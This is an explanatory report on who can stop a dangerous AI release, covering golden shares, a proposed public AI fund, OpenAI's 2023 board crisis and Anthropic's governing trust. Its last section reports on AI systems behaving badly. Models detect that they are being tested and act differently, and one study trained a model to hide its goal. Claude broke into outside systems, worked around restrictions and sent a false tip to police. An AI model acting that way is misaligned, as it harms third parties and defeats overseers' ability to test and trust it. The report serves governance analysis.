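U.S. Steel's golden share is the closest model. It lets the government appoint one independent director, according to S&P Global. A similar director at an AI developer could see the test results. U.S. Steel also needs written consent for major decisions from Donald Trump or his representative while he is president, and from federal agencies afterward, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. In *Letter of November 20, 2025*, Trump (2025) told the company that he held the share and named an official to use its powers.

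If a developer's charter required the same consent for releases, the managers could not lawfully ship the model until the holder agreed. If they tried, the holder could ask a Delaware court for an emergency order, which can take only days. The holder would not have to give reasons unless the charter required them, so the company would have little to challenge in court. It could claim that the holder had acted in bad faith or violated the Constitution. If the president held the share, the company could not sue over an arbitrary decision as it could with an agency, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under the statute that allows such suits. A golden share held by one person could therefore be the fastest way to stop the deceptive model, but also to stop a harmless one.

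With a 5% non-voting stake, the government would have no director to hear of the test. Like any shareholder in a Delaware company, it could request records for a proper purpose, and the company would have five business days to answer before the government could sue. Since 2025, Delaware has mostly limited these requests to formal records, such as board minutes and papers prepared for directors. If the managers never told the board about the deception, those records might not mention it.

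If an employee leaked the result and the developer was a public benefit corporation, the government could sue as a shareholder, arguing that the developer had neglected the public. A judge could in theory delay the release, but 14 days is very little time to prove that the directors had not made an informed decision.

The government's better options would not depend on its shares. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) outlines a 269-page House draft that includes transparency rules for frontier models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from a British defense think tank, treats a recent export-control directive as direct evidence of the control Washington can exert over any AI lab.

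### After the release stops

Delaying the release does not repair the model. A board that controls the company can tell the chief executive to spend three months finding out why the model lied, and to keep employees from using it until then. It can also move researchers over from product work and abolish a bonus that rewarded managers for meeting the release date. A controlling owner needs no rule to give these orders, and they are what it adds to a well-designed license. A regulator can demand a repair before it approves the release, but the developer decides how many people to assign and may keep using the model internally unless the law covers that too. The holder of a golden share can only keep refusing to allow the release.

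A regulator has the advantage when the problem may affect several companies, because it could make every developer run the test that exposed the deception. The Act's ban on coordinating competitors would make it harder for the fund's directors at one company to warn those at another. *An End to AI Competition*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, doubts that anyone could enforce the ban, since the fund's representatives would pursue the same goals in every boardroom. If the ban can't be enforced, the directors would probably share the warning, but they might also share information about prices and release dates.

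## What happened when a nonprofit controlled OpenAI

A public fund that appointed a developer's board could dismiss a chief executive who ignored its safety concerns. The directors of OpenAI's charity had the power to dismiss the company's chief executive, and they removed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Five days later he was back, and most of those directors were leaving the board.

### A company inside a charity

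OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab with no owners or shares, and its directors chose their own successors. The founders, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, wanted to develop AI for everyone's benefit without needing to earn a return, but donations could not buy enough computers. "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," co-founder Ilya Sutskever later testified, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

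In 2019 the directors moved the staff into a new for-profit company so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. Microsoft eventually committed up to $13 billion for 49% of the company. The company capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest investors, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit.

The investors got no control in return for their money. The charity's directors still ran the company, and most of them could not own shares in it. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) quotes a warning that advised every investor to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because the mission came before profit. On paper, the charity had more control than Sanders's bill would give a public fund, which would hold only half the votes.

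Tasha McCauley joined the board in 2018, "cautiously optimistic" that its structure could resist investor pressure. But she testified that the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, according to Piedmont Exedra.

### Five days in November

Much of the evidence about the dismissal comes from a lawsuit by Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and controls a rival developer. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business. A jury in Oakland decided in two hours that he had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). No court has therefore ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. Most of the main figures testified under oath, although several had a lot of money at stake, including Brockman, whose shares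 in OpenAI were worth about $30 billion.

In 2023 the board had six members. Altman and Brockman ran the company, and Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three came from outside: McCauley, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive.

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he compiled evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He sent the 52-page document only to the independent directors, as he confirmed in the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*. Toner testified that no single event led to the dismissal. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the directors acted on a pattern involving Altman's honesty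 and "his resistance of board oversight". Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy.

Safety was part of this, though mostly indirectly. The directors had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Musk's lawyer also contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it did not need one. David Schizer, a law professor and paid expert for Musk's side, said no board could accept this if it was true, even if the model turned out to be safe. An owner that relies on the chief executive for safety information cannot oversee safety if it does not believe him.

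At noon on Friday 17 November the other directors, except Brockman, told Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and director. Their public statement said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no example. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman quit. Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning.

The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, and no court overturned their decision. His supporters had to get the board to reverse it.

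On Saturday, Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's senior managers pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not include letting the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Microsoft was preparing a subsidiary to hire Altman, Brockman and possibly much of the staff. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the legal work took less than 24 hours, according to The American Bazaar. The remaining directors also met Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI.

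On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees that removing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman. By Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever later testified that he was trying to save the company.

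The board gave in on Wednesday. Altman returned as chief executive, every director except D'Angelo left, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. The jury saw texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed who should join the new board. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

### Why the board lost

The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore argued in 1990 that an owner has power over employees because it can deny them equipment they need. Suppose an engineer's work is worth $1 million a year with the best models and computers, and $200,000 without them. An owner that controls the only such equipment can threaten her with a loss of $800,000 a year. If another company offers her the same equipment, she can leave without that loss.

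Microsoft could make that offer because it supplied OpenAI's computers and had rights to its technology. California does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the staff could leave immediately. They also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale in doubt.

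Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, its main supplier of computing power and an alternative employer for its staff. A board that offended Microsoft risked losing money, computing and employees at the same time.

The directors also handled the dismissal badly. Nadella called it "amateur city" and said he could not get clear answers about their reasons. McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", and the board gave staff no evidence to counter this. The directors might have changed the result by telling Microsoft in advance, publishing two or three examples to support their decision, and choosing an interim chief executive who would stay loyal, although employees could still have left for jobs elsewhere.

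Holding firm could also have harmed safety. According to SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed the letter because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care less about safety. The directors could have kept control of the charity while the same people built the same models at a company the charity did not control.

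The directors' attempt to remove Altman seems to have weakened the group inside OpenAI that worried most about safety. Campbell thought the new directors had less safety experience than the old ones. In 2024 the company dissolved two teams that worked on long-term risks, including Campbell's, and Murati and Sutskever left and founded AI companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that the old directors endangered investors and set back their own mission. Some of this might have happened anyway, since Campbell had already seen the company turning from research to products.

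### What two attorneys general saved

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the charity's control. The charity would keep a large shareholding, and the ceiling on investors' returns would be removed. OpenAI was again acting partly because it needed capital, as the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the ceiling.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California stopped the plan. Delaware's, Kathleen Jennings, legally represents the people whom a Delaware charity serves, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that operate there. After talks with both offices, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 that the charity would stay in control, but it still removed the ceiling on investors' returns. The company completed the restructuring on 28 October, on conditions that appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's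 *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a signed agreement with the California Attorney General (2025).

The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole right to appoint the company's directors, although it owns only 26% of the equity. Holders of two-thirds of the other shareholders' votes can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months, but the Foundation chooses the replacements. The company also needs the Foundation's approval to change its mission, sell major assets or create new shares that vote on directors. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. No such rule would bind the directors whom Sanders's fund appointed.

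The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power. It reviews how the company develops and releases models, and can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract also required the company to give the committee an effective right of approval over safety-related actions. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and must receive the information its directors get.

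Bonta's office meets with senior executives every quarter and with members of the Foundation's strategy committee twice a year. The Foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control.

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The nonprofit did try to do so in 2023. Fried, by contrast, worries that a future board could again put investors at risk, because the directors are hardly more constrained than they were in 2023, as he told Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. He also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if it gets in the way of a stock-market listing.

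Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result a substantial improvement on the original plan but objects that the resolution defining the committee's authority is secret, that part-time directors cannot check a company of thousands without full-time staff, and that the two boards consist of almost the same people. OpenAI had until October 2026 to have at least two Foundation directors who did not sit on the company's board. In May the chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that Kolter was the only one.

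The Foundation also has a financial reason to hurry. It will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year. At the $852 billion valuation of May 2026, a delay that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would cost the Foundation about $22 billion, nearly as much as the $25 billion it has pledged to health research and protection against AI's risks. The Foundation has no private owners, but its directors would have to weigh the safety benefits of such a delay against the Foundation's charitable budget.

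### Who stopped the models in 2026

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 look like the conduct that a mission-driven owner should produce.

| Decision | Reason | Who announced or explained it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August: slow work on Astra and pause activities that fell short of new security rules | OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability | The company |
| August: stop reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and hold back its largest planned run | The Hugging Face incident and the Astra results | The company |
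| 20 September to 1 October: pause training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | The company |
| September: shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Poor results in alignment tests | Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief |

The August pause was OpenAI's first over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote that the pause came at "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Some of the caution may have lasted, since in November the company described a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and a review that a model must pass before staff can use it and again before release.

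The public evidence suggests that managers made these decisions. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that test results and expert assessments "have led us to conclude last night" that Astra might be critical. The longer post of 18 August also uses "we" throughout and does not mention the board, the Foundation or the committee. That fits the company's Preparedness Framework, which leaves the first decision to management.

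The committee may still have played a part in private, either by demanding a pause or because managers expected it to demand one. Kolter told the Associated Press in late 2025 that he could not say whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Bonta could ask at one of his quarterly meetings. Not For Private Gain wants the attorneys general to require written records of the committee's decisions on releases, which would answer the question.

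Managers also had reasons to stop that were unrelated to who owned the company. Their framework already committed them to pause development if a model reached the critical level, California's SB 53 had made such commitments binding, and Attorney General Bonta had been investigating the Hugging Face hack since August. A company with ordinary shareholders would have faced the same law and attorney general, so the pauses are weak evidence that the Foundation's control makes OpenAI safer. By late November, Altman and Brockman, whom the board had tried to push aside in 2023, were proposing limits for the whole industry.

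### What a public fund would inherit

Sanders's public fund would have one advantage over the 2023 board. It would own half of every large American AI company, so an engineer who left OpenAI for Microsoft's AI business would still work for a company that the fund half owned. But she could leave for a startup instead, as Murati and Sutskever did, and the tax would not apply to the startup while its sales were small. The fund also could not ask its companies not to hire each other's staff, because such agreements break antitrust law.

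The fund would also depend on suppliers. In 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft also kept its rights to confidential research methods until 2030 or until OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. Before a fund challenged a chief executive, it would need to know that the company could keep its access to computing, and that no supplier could use the company's technology to set up departing staff elsewhere.

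A state could replace lost investment more easily than a charity could, but Sanders's bill bars using the fund's money for rescues. If private investors withdrew their money over a safety decision, the fund would need Congress to pass a new law to replace it while the company ran out of cash.

The fund would probably do better to block a release than to fire the chief executive. A dismissal forces every employee to take sides, and the 2023 board asked them to do so without showing them any evidence. OpenAI's engineers did not revolt in 2026 when their own managers stopped training and shelved a model after bad test results. A fund that wanted to withhold a model would have its best chance if the company's safety staff had already recommended withholding it and the fund could publish their reasons.

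## Anthropic's trust and the record of mission guardians

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI. They gave a few outsiders the right to pick most of their new company's directors, rather than putting it under a charity as OpenAI was. Fried and Reiter call such people mission guardians, because they can override investors to protect a company's stated purpose. A public fund that set safety conduct would also be a mission guardian, so the record of existing ones is evidence of how it might fare.

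### One share, four directors

Outside trustees run the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share of a special class called Class T. The share pays nothing and has no vote on general shareholder business, but it lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That majority is four of seven seats. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors who could balance stockholders' interests against the public's "at key junctures", when a decision would have consequences far outside the company.

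The trust is meant to have five trustees. In October 2026 it had four (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a defense think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. None of them made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was one of the first trustees, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

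Trustees serve one-year terms and own no stake in the company. They choose their own successors, in consultation with Anthropic. The fifth seat became vacant in August when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust to become an Anthropic executive. Barring trustees from owning shares does little to keep them independent if the company can later hire them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, who calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

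### What the trustees can do about a model

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the prospectus, says that the trustees choose directors and advise managers on major decisions but have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article from just before the filing, reported that the trust could also block important decisions under undisclosed terms. In the published share terms, the trust exercises its power through the board.

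The trustees also have a right to advance notice. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described notice of key corporate actions as part of the original design. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter as it stood before the listing, gives as examples a transfer of a sufficiently capable model and a transfer of most of the company's shares. Handing a model's weights to another company would clearly be a transfer, but Anthropic normally launches a model by selling access to it while keeping it on its own servers, which might not be one.

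Notice helps only if the trust can act on it before the launch. As the sole holder of its class of stock, the trust could replace its directors quickly, without having to win a contested election. The new directors would then have to outvote the rest of the board. Frazier found nothing in the prospectus that obliges managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

The trust's power has weakened another check on management. It makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so Anthropic does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust elected both members of the board's safety and risk committee: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House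 official.

### The founders' share

The seven founders also hold a special share, Class F, through a company they own. It has no economic value either, but it always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Public investors hold Class A shares, with one vote each. Most strategic partners hold Class N shares, which have no vote. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which vote only on a few listed matters.

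| Conflict | Who prevails | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trustees and founders want different people in a Class T seat | Trustees | Only the Class T share votes |
| They differ over one of the other three seats, or a shareholder proposal | Founders | They have 50.1% of the votes |
| The trust's four directors want to stop a release and the other three do not | The trust's directors | They are a majority of seven |
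| The same dispute with one of the trust's seats empty | The chief executive, under the charter before the listing | He broke ties on the board |
| The founders cannot agree among themselves | Class A shareholders | The founders' votes are generally cast in the same proportions as Class A votes |
| The trust defies the founders and employees together | Founders and employees | They can overrule the trust |

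The power to overrule the trust has changed hands. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes early descriptions of a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company and some long-standing stockholders could also enforce the trust's terms. Neither the size of that majority nor the trust agreement was public. loops found no such override in the charter, which required the trust's consent to convert the Class T share, and concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement.

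On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees have held the power together since the listing. That gives them a legal route to what Altman and OpenAI's staff won in 2023 by threatening to leave. Outside investors have lost influence because a majority of the general votes now requires the founders.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The Class F share will then lapse, and the board will split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a takeover. If someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

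### What the trust has done so far

The trust's visible acts are its appointments to Anthropic's board. In early 2026 it had elected at most three directors, who sat with Dario and Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. It gained a majority on 14 April, when it appointed Narasimhan, but held it for only a few weeks. Jay Kreps, another director it had elected, resigned in May, and the trust had still not replaced him by 7 October. His departure left the board split three to three, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, holding the casting vote unless he had a conflict of interest.

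Anthropic made its two best-known safety decisions of the year before the trust had that majority. In the first, in February 2026, it dropped an unconditional promise from its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training or delay a release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It committed instead to publishing safety goals and regular risk reports. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

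Under the policy's own rules, the board approved changes after consulting the trust, which had no veto. The trustees' directors could not have outvoted the others. It is also unclear how a guardian of the mission should have voted. A trustee who believed that unilateral pauses make the world more dangerous would have supported the change out of loyalty to the mission, while one who believed that promises matter most when they are hard to keep would have opposed it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic still maintains in its prospectus that slowing the frontier has to be an industry-wide effort.

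The second decision was cautious. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, only to selected organizations, so that they could repair their software first. The trustees may well have pressed for the restriction, but they could only advise it, because the trust would not have its majority for another week. The episode is therefore better evidence of how Anthropic's managers act voluntarily than of a guardian's power to compel them.

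### What half of every class would give a public fund

Sanders's fund bill would double every class of Anthropic's stock, so the public fund would get one new Class T share and one new Class F share. This assumes that the law would override any charter clause barring the new shares.

Class F as a whole holds 50.1% of the general votes, so the founders and the fund would have 25.05% each. The fund's half of the Class A shares would carry another 24.95%, giving it exactly 50%. Some private shareholders never vote. If a fifth of the private Class A votes went uncast, the founders and the remaining private holders would together cast only 45%, and the fund would fill all three general seats. It could remove Dario and Daniela Amodei from the board, but not from their jobs.

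If the founders fell out with one another, the fund would gain more voting power. The founders' votes would follow the Class A votes, at least half of which would be the fund's, so the fund would have at least 62.5% of the votes.

The four other seats would be out of reach. If the fund and the trust tied, the sitting directors would stay, and the trust could no longer remove one who disappointed it. If one resigned, Delaware's default rule would let the remaining Class T directors choose the replacement, so the directors could end up choosing their own successors with no say from either shareholder.

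The fund would thus have three of the seven directors, and would need to persuade one of the trust's four to stop a release or dismiss the chief executive. This is more promising than the tied board it might face elsewhere. The fund would also hold half of the employees' Class E votes, so the founders and employees would probably need its agreement to overrule the trust. A fund that took only half of the Class A shares would have a quarter of the general votes and no directors, and could not protect the trust from being overruled.

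### Guardians who answer to nobody

Fried and Reiter doubt that mission guardians work at all. They argue that a company that appoints guardians must believe that it should serve society as well as investors, that directors chosen by investors will not do so, and that guardians can represent society. They dispute the last belief, calling guardians "agents without principals" because investors cannot replace them and society never chose them.

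Guardians also can't be paid based on how well they do their job, because a company can tie a manager's bonus to profit but has no comparable measure of benefit to humanity. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

Most critics conclude that guardians will do too little. They expect guardians to give way because the company needs capital, its partners and founders have leverage, and employees who own shares want the price to rise. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but they add the opposite danger, that guardians whom nobody can discipline will do too much, hurting investors and setting back the cause they are supposed to protect. They call this "double trouble" and say that it has happened at two of the three companies that have tried such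 guardians.

The count is low because it includes only companies with outside investors and a mission sharply at odds with profit. Bosch and Patagonia belong to mission-driven owners but have no outside investors. Hershey and Novo Nordisk have outside investors, but the trust and foundation that control them mostly want what those investors want.

### The Ben & Jerry's case

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made progressive politics part of the brand. When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a separate board controlled by independent directors who would choose their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the company's "social mission" and "brand integrity", while Unilever kept control of operations and finance.

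For about two decades Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli manufacturer's license, because the directors thought the manufacturer's sales were inconsistent with the company's mission. Customers organized counterboycotts, several American states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor got involved, and lawsuits followed in the United States and Israel. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

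In 2022, before the license ran out, Unilever gave the Israeli manufacturer everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, so the directors' attempt to end the sales had the opposite effect. Because Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, the directors' decisions can no longer hurt the company.

Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's 2023 board as the other case of double trouble. They think Anthropic may have avoided this so far because its stockholders could dismiss the guardians, a power they call a "kill switch". They recommend kill switches to investors in other companies to reduce the risk, and predict that few will adopt guardians without one. They admit that guardians whom investors can fire are more likely to do too little.

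### How far three cases go

Three companies are a very small sample, and it is skewed toward failure because a guardian whose private objection makes managers change a plan leaves no public record. Ben & Jerry's directors may have won many such arguments in their first twenty years, but outsiders cannot count them. Fried has also worked as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes he and Reiter discuss.

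The damage to Unilever is hard to attribute, because its shares fell sharply in January 2022 after investors learned of its failed £50 billion bid for the consumer-health business of the drugmaker GSK, which had nothing to do with ice cream. The reversal of the directors' aim is much clearer, but it is at least as consistent with the directors having too little power. They could make an announcement, but Unilever controlled the operations and the money and had a year to work around them. Like OpenAI's board, they lost to a party that held something they could not do without, which suggests that neither board had enough power for what it attempted.

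OpenAI may not belong on the list. Stokel-Walker recalls that an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had led to Altman's dismissal. If so, the directors did what any board may do when it no longer believes its chief executive, and only Ben & Jerry's remains as a clear case of guardians who sacrificed investors' interests to a mission. But OpenAI commissioned the review, and the distrust was partly about safety.

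Withholding a model also depends less on other people than ending the ice cream sales did, which required Unilever's cooperation for years. The managers only have to refrain from releasing the model, so a guardian with a valid veto gets what it wants immediately. Problems would come later, if investors stopped funding the company or researchers left. So far, investors have not avoided companies with guardians. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October, according to Mowshowitz, and OpenAI's valuation also rose sharply even though its investors could not dismiss the Foundation.

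Public appointment would answer part of Fried and Reiter's objection, because elected officials, whom voters could punish, would choose the commissioners of Sanders's fund. The fund would also hold shares in every large American developer, which would partly address another of Fried and Reiter's worries, that companies without guardians will take the business that guarded ones give up. But the public's benefit would be no easier to measure, and the commissioners' five unranked goals would not help. Commissioners who answered to politicians might also do too much for reasons unrelated to safety.

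The usual form of investor override would not work against such a fund, because the other shareholders could not reach a majority without the fund's half of the votes. Congress could overrule the commissioners by passing a law, but that is slow and needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The law creating the fund could instead give investors a narrower right. For example, the fund's directors might be able to hold back a model for 60 days on their own authority, after which private shareholders could demand that an outside panel review the evidence. Investors would be most tempted to use a full override when a delay was costing them the most, which may be when the model is most capable and the public has the most to lose from its release.

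## Whether owners and boards can tell if a model is safe

The power to hold back models is useful only to people who can tell which ones are dangerous. Only one of the seven commissioners of Sanders's fund would need any experience with AI, and none of Anthropic's trustees made a career in AI safety. People in these positions learn about a model mainly from the company that built it, so what they know depends on how safety findings get from the company's testers to the board.

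### From the test to the boardroom

Testers can show that a model is capable of a dangerous act by getting it to perform the act once. Showing that a model will behave well is much harder, because it may act differently in ordinary use, and some models can detect that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a self-assessment from August, lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

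A clean result is therefore worth only as much as the test's ability to catch a bad model. Let *p* be the chance that a model is seriously misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Suppose the tests expose a misaligned model with probability *d* and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model is misaligned is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

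If the chance *p* that a model is misaligned is 5% and the tests catch half of all misaligned models, a clean result lowers that chance to 2.6%. If the tests catch only a fifth, because misaligned models behave well when they recognize a test, it lowers the chance to 4%. Directors learn little from hearing that a model passed unless they also know *d*, the share of misaligned models the tests catch, and nobody has a reliable figure for it.

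Researchers can estimate *d* by planting a flaw and seeing who finds it. For the 2025 paper *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. One model and four teams make a small sample, but the result suggests that even skilled people need deep access to a model to find a hidden flaw.

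Owners and boards also depend on someone noticing what a model did. Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organizations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a batch of records that included a fourth break-in, from January. Staff found the batch in August while gathering material for METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious.

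*Who Can Say No?* recounts that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorized network traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some American government sites. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported. Anthropic considered the impact of these actions minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A board that met every month would have met about twice before anyone could have told it about the tip.

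Managers must then decide what the finding means. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists critics' complaints, including one about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test. The company later retreated from the letter. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a security failure but also two faults in the model: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A director who knew only about the misconfiguration would have asked for better network settings, while one who knew about the model's faults would have asked whether to keep using it.

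The finding can also change as people write it up. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it hid how close to two the company thought the figure was.

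The public report is 186 pages long, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's commentary. Few directors will read all of it before a vote, so most will depend on a briefing from managers, some of whom want the model released.

### What directors and shareholders may see

A fund's director could use the right to inspect company records to read the private version of a risk report or the safety team's objections. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that when a director represents a shareholder on a board, courts generally presume that the shareholder may see the same information as the director. Sanders's bill leaves open whether the fund's directors may share safety tests with the commission, and this presumption would help them do so.

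| Evidence about a model | Shareholder without a director | Director | METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public risk report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private risk report | Only if a court orders it | On request | Yes |
| Benchmark scores of unreleased models | No | On request | Yes, but METR could publish little |
| Hands-on use of unreleased models | No | If the board arranges it | Limited |
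| Researchers' opinions | No | If the director seeks them out | About 15 interviews |

A shareholder with no director on the board depends on what the company chooses to publish for information. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger of its technology and treats alignment problems as ordinary engineering ones. Investors who read only that document would be less worried than the company's own researchers.

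### What directors must watch

Delaware's corporation statute protects directors who approve something they don't understand if they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, or from experts it chose with care. This protection holds even when the reports turn out to be wrong. But directors have a duty to make sure that important information reaches them.

This duty of oversight takes its name from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that had paid doctors to refer patients. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and consciously ignore its warnings. Because shareholders must prove bad faith, they rarely win.

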